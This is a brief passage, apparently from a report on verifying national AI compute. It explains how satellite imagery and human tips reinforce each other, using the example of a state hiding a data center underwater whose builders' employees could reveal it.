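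The two kinds of evidence also affect each other. An intelligence service can use a satellite image to decide whom to approach, and inspectors can use a tip to decide where to look. Hiding from one may increase the risk of exposure through the other. For example, a state could put a data center underwater to avoid satellites, but Baker and colleagues point out that it might have to hire one of the few companies that have built such a facility, and that company's employees could talk.
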